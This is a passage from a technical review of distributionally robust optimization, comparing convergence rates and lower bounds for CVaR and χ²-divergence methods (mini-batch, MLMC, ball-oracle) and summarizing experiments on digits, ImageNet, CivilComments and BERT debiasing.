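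The closest competitor is stochastic gradient descent on the dual form, which treats the threshold $\eta$ as one more parameter. For CVaR, each step draws a single example. If its loss is above $\eta$, the method takes a gradient step scaled up by $1/\alpha$ and raises $\eta$; otherwise it leaves the model unchanged and lowers $\eta$ slightly. With the right threshold, only a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples would trigger the large step. But many more do when the threshold is too low, and the guarantee has a factor of $\alpha^{-2}$ because it must cover that case. The mini-batch and MLMC methods avoid this by computing the best threshold for each batch.

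With the χ² constraint, the dual form has a second multiplier, which appears in a denominator. Namkoong and Duchi (2016), in *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences*, observed that the method becomes unstable as this multiplier approaches zero. Ghosh, Squillante and Wollega (2018), in *Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning with Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found in their experiments that this is likely to happen. They instead used mini-batch gradients with a batch size that grows toward $N$, but gave no bound on the convergence rate.

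Primal-dual methods keep an explicit weight for each of the $N$ examples and alternate between updating the model and updating the weights. Namkoong and Duchi designed data structures that reduce the computation per iteration of their primal-dual method to order $\log N$, but at a fixed radius the number of iterations still grows in proportion to $N$. Curi and colleagues (2019) developed a primal-dual method for CVaR that outperformed the dual method in practice, but its worst-case bound also grows in proportion to $N$.

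The following rates from Levy and colleagues leave out constants and logarithms.

| Method | CVaR | χ² penalty | Extra conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch | $N\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $N\varepsilon^{-2}$ | None |
| Primal-dual (Curi and colleagues) | $N\varepsilon^{-2}$ | – | None |
| Stochastic gradient on the dual | $\alpha^{-2}\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\lambda^{-2}\varepsilon^{-2}$ | None |
| Mini-batch | $\alpha^{-1}\varepsilon^{-4}$ | $\lambda^{-1}\varepsilon^{-3}$ | None |
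| Mini-batch, accelerated | $\alpha^{-1}\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\lambda^{-1}\varepsilon^{-2}$ | Smooth loss; for CVaR also losses without gaps |
| MLMC | $\alpha^{-1}\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\lambda^{-1}\varepsilon^{-2}$ | None |

With $N$ a million and both $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the CVaR column gives ten billion gradients for the full-batch method, 100 million for the dual method and one million for MLMC. MLMC clearly improves on full-batch training at this scale, but its hundredfold improvement over the dual method is in doubt because the MLMC bound contains a squared logarithm that the dual bound lacks. With $B=1$ that factor is about 190 here, enough to cancel the advantage. At $\alpha=0.001$, the MLMC bound is about four times smaller than the dual bound even with the logarithm included, ignoring constants.

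## Theory: lower bounds, the χ² constraint and Carmon's faster methods

For CVaR and the χ² penalty, the MLMC rates are close to the best possible for any method that draws its examples at random. Levy and colleagues proved this in a standard oracle model. At each step the algorithm picks a point $x$, and the oracle draws an example $S$ from the training distribution, independently of $x$, and returns the loss $\ell(x;S)$ and its gradient. The lower bound counts only queries to the oracle, so it applies to every method of this kind, however much computation the method does between queries.

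### Lower bounds

For CVaR, any algorithm that makes fewer than about $(GR)^2/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ queries has an expected error above $\varepsilon$ on some convex, $G$-Lipschitz problem. The MLMC guarantee matches this lower bound up to a squared logarithmic factor.

The factor $1/\alpha$ reflects how few samples come from the tail. Suppose $\alpha=0.01$ and every loss is 0 or 1. If a share $p\le\alpha$ of the examples has loss 1, the CVaR is $p/\alpha$, so distinguishing a CVaR of 1 from 0.9 requires distinguishing $p=1\%$ from $p=0.9\%$. A sample of 10,000 contains about 100 high-loss examples in the first case and 90 in the second, with a standard deviation of about 10 in both, so even a sample this large barely separates the two cases. An ordinary average needs only about 100 examples for the same accuracy. In general, an error of $\varepsilon$ in the CVaR corresponds to an error of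 $\alpha\varepsilon$ in $p$. The standard error of $p$ after $T$ samples is about $\sqrt{\alpha/T}$, so $T$ must be of order $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$. About $\alpha T$ of those samples come from the tail, which is of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$, as for an ordinary average.

To apply this to optimization, Levy and colleagues used the loss $\ell(x;s)=x\cdot s$ and two nearly indistinguishable distributions with different optimal values of $x$. An accurate minimizer could therefore be used to tell which distribution produced the data. Because $x$ is a single number, the bound holds even for models with one parameter. It also holds if each query returns the drawn example's entire loss function. Li later showed that even evaluating the CVaR of one fixed model takes on the order of $B^2/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ samples. When $GR$ and $B$ are comparable, finding the best model therefore takes about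 as many samples, up to logarithmic factors, as estimating one model's robust loss.

The proof of the lower bound for the χ² penalty uses a hard function hidden among uninformative examples. With probability $\lambda/(GR)$ a query returns a standard hard function from convex optimization, and otherwise it returns a constant loss of $-GR$. At this penalty strength the worst distribution puts all its weight on the informative examples, so the robust loss equals the hard function up to a constant. Minimizing it takes on the order of $(GR)^2/\varepsilon^2$ informative queries, and only one query in $GR/\lambda$ is informative. The construction needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ parameters, up to a logarithmic factor, so the penalty problem could be easier for small models.

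### Why the χ² constraint is harder

Levy and colleagues proved that, under the χ² constraint, for every batch size there is a problem on which the mini-batch gradient has large variance. The MLMC estimator has the same defect, so its guarantees do not apply to this constraint.

Under a hard constraint, the worst distribution usually lies at the full distance $\rho$ from uniform, however small the differences between the losses. In a batch of 1,000 with $\rho=0.5$, where half the losses are 0 and half are 0.001, all the weight goes to the upper half, just as it would if those losses were 1. If one example instead has a loss of 1, it gets about 3% of the weight, which uses nearly all of the allowed distance, and the share of the upper half falls from 100% to 49%. If such examples make up a thousandth of the data, about 37% of batches contain none, and the gradient estimate jumps between two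 quite different values. A larger batch has the same problem with rarer examples. Under a penalty with $\lambda=1$, a difference of 0.001 barely affects the weights, and the jump disappears.

The mini-batch estimator still gives a guarantee, since its norm never exceeds $G$, but the complexity is of order $\rho\,\varepsilon^{-4}$. To improve on this, Levy and colleagues returned to the penalty through the identity

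$$\mathcal L_{\chi^2}(x;P_0)=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\mathcal L^{\lambda}_{\chi^2\text{-pen}}(x;P_0)+\lambda\rho\Big\}.$$

In the ten-example case with $\rho=1$, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.537. The penalty objective is then 1.017, and adding $\lambda\rho$ gives 1.55, the value of the constrained objective. The method runs stochastic gradient descent on $x$ and $\lambda$ together, using MLMC estimates for both. The derivative in $\lambda$ is $\rho$ minus the worst-case weights' divergence from uniform, so a step raises $\lambda$ when the divergence exceeds $\rho$ and lowers it when the divergence is below $\rho$.

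The noise in these estimates grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero, so the method restricts $\lambda$ to the range from $\varepsilon/(2\rho)$ to $B/\rho$. The upper limit does not exclude the best $\lambda$, because losses lie between 0 and $B$ and so $\lambda\rho$ cannot exceed $B$ there. Raising a smaller $\lambda$ to the lower limit does not increase the penalty objective, and it increases $\lambda\rho$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$.

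### The doubling scheme

For a range from $\lambda_{\min}$ to $\lambda_{\max}$, the complexity is of order

$$\Big(1+\frac{B}{\lambda_{\min}}\Big)\,\frac{(GR)^2+B^2\lambda_{\max}^2/\lambda_{\min}^2+\lambda_{\max}^2\rho^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithms. The squared ratio is expensive because $\lambda$ may have to travel the length of the whole range while the noise is as large as it is at the lower end. Over the full range the ratio is $2B/\varepsilon$. Its square contributes $\varepsilon^{-2}$ and the first factor contributes $\rho\,\varepsilon^{-1}$, for a total of order $\rho\,\varepsilon^{-5}$, which is worse than mini-batches.

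Levy and colleagues therefore split the range into intervals whose endpoints differ by a factor of two, and solved the problem separately on each. With $B=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, about eleven intervals suffice. The squared ratio is now 4 on every interval, so only the first factor grows as $\lambda$ shrinks. The interval with the smallest $\lambda$ requires the most computation, about $\rho\,\varepsilon^{-3}$, and the amount decreases geometrically across the other intervals as $\lambda$ grows. The interval containing the best $\lambda$ is not known in advance, so the method estimates the objective for each solution and keeps the solution with the lowest estimate. This selection takes no more computation than the optimization.

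With $B=\rho=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, a single interval takes $10^{10}$ gradient evaluations, mini-batches take $10^8$, and the doubling scheme takes $10^6$, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The best known lower bound, which Duchi and Namkoong proved in their 2018 paper, is $\rho\,\varepsilon^{-2}$, or $10^4$ here.

This gap of a factor $1/\varepsilon$ was open in 2020, and no result published by December 2026 appears to close it. Li's bounds suggest that the difficulty lies in optimization, because order $(B/\varepsilon)^2$ samples, up to logarithms, are enough to evaluate the χ² robust loss for a fixed model and a fixed radius. Li left optimizing over models for future work. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Stochastic First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, gave a method for problems with several robust constraints, such as fairness requirements.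 Its number of iterations barely depends on the number of examples and parameters. But they let the χ² radius shrink like $1/N$, so their result does not settle the fixed-radius case.

For very small models, a cutting-plane method on a subsample has a better rate. Levy and colleagues noted that it takes roughly $\rho^2d^2\varepsilon^{-2}$ gradients, where $d$ is the number of parameters. At $\rho=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, this is below $\rho\,\varepsilon^{-3}$ for models with up to about 30 parameters. The gap may also matter little in practice, because users rarely have a particular $\rho$ in mind. Levy and colleagues suggested tuning $\lambda$ directly on validation data instead, and the faster penalty rate then applies.

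### When dataset size matters again

The 2020 rates don't contain $N$, but they contain $1/\alpha$ and $\rho$, which can be as large as $N$. At $\alpha=1/N$, CVaR is the loss of the single worst example, and the rate $\alpha^{-1}\varepsilon^{-2}$ equals the full-batch rate $N\varepsilon^{-2}$. The rate for the χ² constraint matches it at a smaller value, $\rho=N\varepsilon$. With a million examples and $\varepsilon=0.001$, this is $\rho=1{,}000$, at which the constraint protects subgroups of about 500 examples or more. If the losses satisfy the gap-free condition, however, mini-batches can minimize even the maximum loss with a complexity of order $\varepsilon^{-3}$.

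Carmon's later work addresses large uncertainty sets without that condition. Carmon, Jambulapati and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Inside the Ball*, minimized the maximum of $N$ convex losses with a complexity of order $N\varepsilon^{-2/3}+\varepsilon^{-8/3}$, compared with $N\varepsilon^{-2}$ for earlier methods. They also proved that every method that queries individual losses and gradients needs at least order $N\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ queries. Carmon and Hausler (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration*, extended the approach to Group DRO and to uncertainty sets defined by any $f$-divergence, a family that includes CVaR and the χ² constraint. Their rate is

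$$N\varepsilon^{-2/3}+\varepsilon^{-2},$$

whatever the size of the uncertainty set.

### How the ball method works

The method repeatedly calls a ball optimization oracle, a subroutine that approximately minimizes the objective within a small distance $r$ of a centre. Moving from ball to ball in a straight line across a domain of diameter $R$ would take about $R/r$ calls. An accelerated scheme, which chooses each new centre as a weighted average of earlier points, needs about $(R/r)^{2/3}$. The radius $r$ is proportional to $\varepsilon/G$, up to a logarithmic factor, so at $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $G=R=1$ the number of calls falls from about 1,000 to about 100.

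Each call begins by evaluating all $N$ losses at the centre and computing the worst-case weights there. It then runs stochastic gradient descent inside the ball, drawing examples according to those weights instead of uniformly. This samples hard examples more often and removes the factor $1/\alpha$. Because the weights change slightly away from the centre, the method multiplies each gradient by an importance weight, the example's weight at the current point divided by its weight at the centre. The passes over the data contribute $N\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ to the total complexity, and the stochastic steps contribute $\varepsilon^{-2}$.

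A small ball alone does not keep the importance weights bounded. Under CVaR, an example just below the cutoff has weight zero at the centre but can have the maximum weight nearby, so the ratio of the two weights can be infinite. Carmon and Hausler fixed this by adding an entropy term $\varepsilon'\sum_i q_i\log q_i$ to the penalty on the weights, with $\varepsilon'=\varepsilon/(2\log N)$. This term changes the objective by at most $\varepsilon/2$. They proved that, for any original divergence, the logarithm of an example's weight then changes by at most $1/\varepsilon'$ per unit of change in the difference between its loss and the shared threshold.

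They set the radius to $r=\varepsilon'/G$, so no loss changes by more than $\varepsilon'$ inside the ball. They also proved that the best threshold moves by no more than the largest change in any loss, so it also moves by at most $\varepsilon'$. The difference between loss and threshold therefore changes by at most $2\varepsilon'$, and the importance weight is at most $e^2\approx7.4$. This bounds the variance of the gradient estimates, so standard convergence results apply.

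Group DRO poses another difficulty because a group's weight depends on the exponential of its average loss, and computing that average exactly can take up to $N$ evaluations. Putting a single example's loss in the exponent gives a biased estimate. Carmon and Hausler removed the bias with an MLMC estimator that needs only a constant number of evaluations on average. Since the exponential is smooth, the level probabilities of Blanchet, Glynn and Pei work here. With $M$ groups and bounded losses, an existing primal-dual method takes $M\varepsilon^{-2}$ evaluations, so the ball method is faster once $M$ exceeds about $N\varepsilon^{4/3}$, which is 100 groups for a million examples and $\varepsilon=0.001$.

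### The rates compared

The following counts are for $N=10^6$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-3}$, without constants and logarithms.

| Method | CVaR, α = 0.1 | CVaR, α = 0.001 | CVaR, α = 10⁻⁶ | χ² constraint, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch | $10^{12}$ | $10^{12}$ | $10^{12}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| MLMC (2020) | $10^7$ | $10^9$ | $10^{12}$ | $10^9$ |
| Ball method (2022) | $10^8$ | $10^8$ | $10^8$ | $10^8$ |

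For CVaR, the two newer methods need the same number of evaluations at $\alpha=0.01$. For the χ² constraint, the ball method needs fewer whenever $\rho$ exceeds 0.1. At $\alpha=0.001$, the ball method needs fewer evaluations than the CVaR lower bound of $10^9$. That bound doesn't apply to it, because the bound covers only methods that receive random examples, and the ball method chooses which examples to evaluate.

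The leading term of the ball method's bound also contains the factor $\log^{11/3}(NGR/\varepsilon)$, which is about 67,000 here. Including it gives nearly $7\times10^{12}$, more than the full-batch method. At $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, the ball method's bound is about half the full-batch count. These worst-case bounds have unknown constants, so they do not predict running times, but they do not guarantee a speedup at ordinary accuracies either. Carmon and Hausler themselves noted practical obstacles: the acceleration scheme requires a computationally intensive bisection search, and the target accuracy fixes the ball radius and the amount of smoothing in advance.

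The rate is also not optimal for moderate $\alpha$. Carmon and Hausler asked whether a bound such as $N+\alpha^{-1}\varepsilon^{-2/3}+\varepsilon^{-2}$ is possible. At $\alpha=0.001$, this bound would be about two million gradients.

### Non-convex losses

All of these convergence guarantees assume convex losses, so they don't cover neural networks trained end to end. Theoretical results for non-convex losses usually guarantee only an $\varepsilon$-stationary point, where the norm of the objective's gradient is at most $\varepsilon$. If the objective is convex on a domain of diameter $R$, its value at such a point is within $\varepsilon R$ of the minimum. Without convexity, the point may be a saddle point or a poor local minimum, where the model can still have a high worst-case loss.

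In *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved such a result for the constrained problem with smooth, bounded losses. They worked with the dual form, which is convex in $\lambda$ and the threshold even when the loss is not convex in $x$. Like Levy and colleagues, they kept $\lambda$ above a small value $\lambda_0$, which changes the objective by at most $2\lambda_0\rho$. The computation per step does not depend on $N$, and the total computation is of order $\varepsilon^{-3k_*-5}$, where $k_*$ is the exponent from Duchi and Namkoong's dual form. For the χ² constraint this is $\varepsilon^{-11}$, or $10^{11}$ even at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The exponent is large partly because the bound on the dual objective's smoothness constant grows like $\lambda_0^{-3}$ as $\lambda_0$ shrinks.

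The penalized problem is easier. *Revisiting Large-Scale Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* cites a rate of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ for a 2021 method with normalized momentum. Normalizing the steps helps because the objective curves more sharply where its gradient is large.

For Kullback–Leibler divergence constraints, *Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size* gives a method with a constant batch size and a nearly optimal rate for reaching a stationary point. Zhang and colleagues objected that the existing approach to this divergence has exponential complexity. Li's related lower bound shows that even evaluating the Kullback–Leibler robust loss to accuracy $\varepsilon$ can take a number of samples exponential in $1/\varepsilon$.

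The ball method has no guarantee for non-convex problems yet. Carmon and Hausler suggested combining it with a 2017 technique by Carmon, Duchi, Sidford and Oliver Hinder that converts accelerated convex methods into faster methods for smooth non-convex problems.

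## Experiments: speed, subgroup performance and neural networks

The guarantees for the 2020 methods require convex losses, and Levy and colleagues chose two test problems that meet this condition. In both, they took a neural network trained in the ordinary way, kept it fixed, and used DRO only to train a linear classifier on its features. The loss was the log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class) plus a penalty on large weights.

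The first problem repeats a digit-recognition experiment by Duchi and Namkoong. The training data are the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST and 600 images of typed digits. The features come from a small convolutional network trained only on the handwritten images. Each combination of digit and source (handwritten or typed) is a subgroup, and the typed 9s were usually the hardest. The second problem uses ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, with features from ResNet-50, a widely used image network. To the team's knowledge, it was the largest DRO problem anyone had solved.

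### Speed

The table shows how many epochs each method needed to come within 2% of the best training objective found in any run. One epoch is $N$ single-example gradient evaluations.

| Problem and objective | Batch of 50 | Batch of 500 | Batch of 5,000 | Full batch | Full batch ÷ best mini-batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CVaR, α = 0.02 | 189 | 115 | 193 | 1,035 | 9.0 |
| Digits, χ² constraint, ρ = 1 | not reached | 74 | 60 | 570 | 9.5 |
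| Digits, χ² penalty, λ = 0.05 | 107 | 104 | 131 | 1,680 | 16.2 |
| ImageNet, CVaR, α = 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 245 | 27 |
| ImageNet, χ² constraint, ρ = 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 160 | 32 |
| ImageNet, χ² penalty, λ = 0.4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 180 | 36 |

The advantage over full-batch training was larger on the larger dataset, as the theory predicts, but the two problems also differ in many ways besides size.

Gradient counts are only a rough guide to running time. Training on ImageNet with the χ² penalty on four CPUs took 16.5 minutes with batches of 5,000 and 380 minutes with the full-batch method. Batches of 50 needed the same five epochs as batches of 5,000 but took 116 minutes, because small batches leave less to compute in parallel and each step has a fixed overhead. Batches of 10 took 850 minutes, more than twice as long as full-batch training, even though they used about 1/25 as many gradients.

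On ImageNet, total work barely changed between batch sizes of 50 and 5,000 because the best step size grew in proportion to the batch size, from 0.0005 to 0.05 for CVaR. This growth is expected if the variance of the gradient estimate falls like $1/n$, where $n$ is the batch size. At a batch size of 50,000, the best step size was only four times larger than at 5,000, and the work doubled. The χ² constraint showed nearly the same pattern, although its gradient estimates can have high variance in the worst case.

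### Why small batches worked

The bounds on bias are almost uninformative at batch sizes of 10 or 50, yet batches of 50 met the 2% target in every case except the χ² constraint on digits. They met it even at $\alpha=0.02$, where a batch of 50 puts all its weight on the single hardest example. Levy and colleagues considered two explanations. Either the surrogate objective is much closer to the true one than the bounds guarantee, or the two are far apart but have nearly the same minimizer.

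To decide between them, they took the final classifiers from the runs with batches of 10 and measured the gap between the two objectives at various batch sizes, in most cases by averaging the robust loss over 50,000 random batches. The gap was large for small batches, which rules out the first explanation. It shrank like $1/n$ in every case except the χ² constraint on digits. They suggested that the gap may be nearly constant in $x$, but did not test this further. A constant gap lowers the whole objective without changing where its minimum is, so minimizing the surrogate can still give a good solution to the original problem.

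The same measurements help explain why the MLMC estimator was slower, despite its better guarantee. With the χ² penalty and a smallest batch of 10, it did not come within 2% of the optimum on either dataset by the end of the run. The log loss is smooth and the bias for CVaR shrank quickly, so mini-batches already met the conditions for the optimal rate, and MLMC only added variance.

Small batches do less well with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which makes an example's weight grow exponentially with its loss. For this objective, *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues, 2026) compares the mini-batch estimator, as a baseline, with an estimator based on a modified divergence that caps the weights. The latter learns one shared threshold along with the model, as stochastic gradient descent on the dual does, so its approximation error doesn't depend on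 the batch size. On a linear regression of California house prices, the two performed about equally at batches of 1,000, but the mini-batch estimator was typically worse at 10 and 100.

They also predicted incomes from census data, training mostly on Californians and testing mostly on people from Mississippi. With batches of 10, the mini-batch estimator reached an objective of 109.3, and the new estimator reached 106.0 at its better setting. The prediction error on the hardest racial group differed less, at 75,800 for the mini-batch estimator and 74,700 to 74,900 for the new one. The bias therefore affected the objective but had little effect on the prediction error, which is the measure that matters to users. This result is consistent with the earlier findings for CVaR and χ², since Li's lower bound shows that the KL objective can be exponentially harder to estimate.

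### Rival methods

Three of the four NeurIPS referees for Levy and colleagues' paper asked for a comparison with existing algorithms. The fourth asked for its running time to be compared with that of plain stochastic gradient descent. The final version includes the comparison with existing algorithms, but it reports running times only for the robust methods, so they don't show how much longer DRO takes than ordinary training.

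Levy and colleagues first compared the mini-batch method with stochastic gradient descent on the dual form, which they ran on digits with batches of 500. The dual method matched the mini-batch method at $\alpha=0.02$ but fell further behind as they reduced $\alpha$ to 0.0002, where CVaR averages only about twelve examples. This agrees with the factor $\alpha^{-2}$ in the dual method's bound. The results with the χ² penalty showed the same trend.

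The second method compared with mini-batches was a primal-dual method. It did better than mini-batches on digits, by a wide margin for the χ² constraint, but clearly worse on ImageNet. Its worst-case bound grows with $N$ because the bound assumes that every example may have a high loss. The quantity that matters in the proof is the sum of the squared losses, and the model misclassifies fewer than 100 training digits, compared with more than 100,000 ImageNet photographs. This would explain the difference in results, and it suggests that the method suits data that the model can fit almost perfectly.

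It was also harder to tune. The best step size for the example weights ranged from 0.003 for CVaR on digits to $3\times10^{-11}$ for the χ² constraint on ImageNet. A step size that is too large usually makes the method settle on a poor solution instead of diverging, so the mistake is easy to miss.

### Performance on the hardest groups

A faster optimizer is useful only if the robust objective gives better models. On digits, DRO reduced the worst subgroup's test loss by 17.5 to 27% compared with ERM, but improved its accuracy only slightly. Average accuracy did not visibly change, and average loss was slightly higher. On ImageNet, DRO reduced the loss on the ten worst classes by 5 to 10% and raised accuracy on them by about 4 points. With 50 test images per class, that is about 20 more images classified correctly out of 500. Average loss rose by up to 10%, and average accuracy fell by about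 1 point.

The comparison with ERM was reasonably fair, because the team also tuned ERM's regularization for the worst subgroup. Training with DRO used no subgroup labels, but the team chose the size of the uncertainty set on validation data that had them. A user without subgroup labels would need another way to choose $\alpha$, $\rho$ or $\lambda$. Test performance peaked well before the training objective converged. For CVaR on digits, it peaked in fewer than 50 epochs, while coming within 2% of the training optimum took at least 115. The speed measurements above therefore don't directly measure how long it takes to get a good model.

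The subgroup guarantee does not explain the gain on typed digits. They make up 600 of the 60,600 examples, just under 1%, while CVaR at $\alpha=0.02$ covers only groups of at least 2%, and the χ² constraint at $\rho=1$ covers only groups of at least a third. Covering all the typed digits would require $\alpha$ of about 0.0099 or $\rho=50$, and covering the roughly 60 typed images of a single digit would require $\alpha$ of about 0.001 or $\rho$ of about 500.

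The actual settings can still raise the typed images' share of the weight to about 50% under CVaR and 15% under the constraint. Since the log loss is never negative, the average training loss is at most about twice the CVaR on typed digits and about 20 times the CVaR on typed 9s. These bounds are too loose to guarantee a 17.5% improvement, so the gain is an empirical result for this dataset. The same is true of the gain on ImageNet, where ten classes make up about 1% of the data and $\alpha$ was 0.1.

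The small effect on accuracy has a theoretical explanation. Hu, Niu, Sato and Sugiyama pointed out in 2018 that DRO applied to the 0–1 loss only re-expresses average accuracy. Levy and colleagues agreed and added that the log loss often stands in for the 0–1 loss, especially when a model can classify nearly everything correctly. This fits their results, since the accuracy gain was smallest on digits, the easier problem.

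They replied that the log loss matters in its own right because it measures calibration, or how far the model's probabilities can be trusted. In a two-class problem, classifiers that give the correct class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 are equally accurate, but their log losses are 0.51 and 0.11. They expected DRO to help most when the data contain distinct subgroups and users need reliable probabilities for all of them. They also expected methods that directly target known subgroups to do better than DRO on those subgroups.

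### Training whole networks

The released code works with any PyTorch model and adds three lines to a training loop, so others could easily apply DRO to whole neural networks. An early comparison, in Liu and colleagues' *Just Train Twice* (2021), found that CVaR gave only small gains in worst-group accuracy over ERM, while the paper's simpler method gave substantial gains. That method trains a first model with ERM, collects the training examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra weight on those examples. Like CVaR, it upweights hard examples without group labels.

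They traced the difference to which examples each method upweights. On one dataset, Just Train Twice consistently upweighted nearly 90% of the worst group. CVaR chooses its examples anew as the losses change, so its emphasis shifted between the worst group and the others, and at times it upweighted as little as 20% of the worst group. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the examples CVaR selected were slightly more likely to belong to the worst group, but $\alpha$ was so small that they included only 13% of that group, compared with nearly 95% for Just Train Twice. Just Train Twice still needs group labels for a small validation set.

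Another difficulty arises when a large network fits its training data perfectly. If no training loss exceeds 0.01, the average loss and the CVaR at every level lie between 0 and 0.01, so reweighting the examples can barely change the objective. Carmon later studied a related question with Yoav Wald, Gal Yona and Uri Shalit. In *Malign Overfitting* (2023), they proved that in a simple classification problem, no model that fits the training data perfectly can satisfy certain invariance properties desired for fairness or robustness. They also gave an algorithm that finds a model with these properties by not fitting the data perfectly. The theorem suggests that changing the loss will not be enough if training continues until every example fits, although it isn't about CVaR or χ² objectives.

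### Outliers

If the 600 typed images had been mislabeled images instead, CVaR at $\alpha=0.02$ could still have given them half the weight. Zhai and colleagues studied this problem in *DORO* (2021). According to *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024), their experiments showed that standard DRO becomes unstable and performs poorly when the data contain outliers. Their remedy leaves out the worst-fitting examples at each gradient step and applies DRO to the rest. *Contextures* (2025) notes that this differs from cleaning the data beforehand because no example is permanently removed.

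*DORO* formalizes the limit of this remedy as a choice between two models. In a numerical version, one model has a loss of 0.5 on every example, and the other has a loss of 10 on 1% of the examples and 0 on the rest. If the 1% are a real minority, the first model is better, because its CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is 0.5 and the second model's is 1. If they are outliers, the second model is better, because it has zero loss on all the other examples. The training data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both without further information.

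### Tests from 2026

In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) tested CVaR and the χ² constraint on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments with two classes. They computed the worst-case weights within each batch, as the mini-batch estimator does. The model was again a linear classifier, trained on fixed word-count features. Each group combines one of eight identities mentioned in the comment, such as "Muslim" or "female", with one of the two labels.

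| Objective | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| CVaR | 83.5% | 23.0% |
| χ² constraint | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| Group DRO | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 82.8% | 51.6% |

The two objectives without group labels improved the worst group's accuracy about tenfold. Hu's argument doesn't rule this out, because training used a graded loss rather than the 0–1 loss. But the classifiers still got more than three-quarters of the worst group wrong, and the standard deviation of their worst-group accuracy across 20 repetitions was 5 to 6 points. Group DRO did much better by using the group labels. The best method combines Group DRO with protection against individual bad examples and trains only on typical comments. For every robust method with a strength setting, that setting was chosen using worst-group accuracy on labeled validation data.

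For the χ² constraint, Chen and colleagues let the radius $\rho$ grow with the batch size $n$, and this selection led to an extreme value, $\rho=(n-1)/4$. By the share formula, this radius fully protects any group with a share of at least $2/(n+1)$, or about two examples per batch.

Their regression test on California house prices showed almost no benefit from DRO. They trained on the eastern half of the data and tested on the western fifth. CVaR had a mean absolute error of about \$130,000, compared with \$127,000 for ERM, and its worst 2% of errors averaged \$272,000, compared with \$277,000. The χ² constraint gave almost the same results as ERM. Apparently, reweighting the eastern houses can't make up for having no western houses in the training data.

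*Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) applies DRO to whole neural networks. It fine-tunes four language models of the BERT family to predict masked words in sentences about demographic groups. One of its objectives, top-k DRO, averages the $k$ largest losses in a batch of $n$, which is the mini-batch estimator for CVaR at $\alpha=k/n$. The paper evaluates the models with StereoSet, a test that combines how often a model prefers sensible completions with how evenly it chooses between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical ones. A perfect score is 100.

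Four models and three sets of training sentences gave twelve comparisons. Top-k DRO scored higher than ERM in ten of them and higher than Group DRO in seven. On the smallest training set, it raised RoBERTa's score from 62 to 72 but lowered BERT's from 68 to 57. The method proposed by Gandhi and colleagues, which combines top-k losses with learned groups and demographic labels, scored highest in all twelve, between 77 and 82.

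They fine-tuned each model only once per method, so it is unclear how much of the variation is chance. Also, CVaR bounds the loss of the worst group, whereas StereoSet measures a preference for stereotypes. On a second test, of bias in the models' sentence representations, top-k DRO had mixed effects even within one model. With the largest training set, it reduced RoBERTa's gender bias from 0.97 to 0.41 but raised its racial bias from 0.54 to 0.66.
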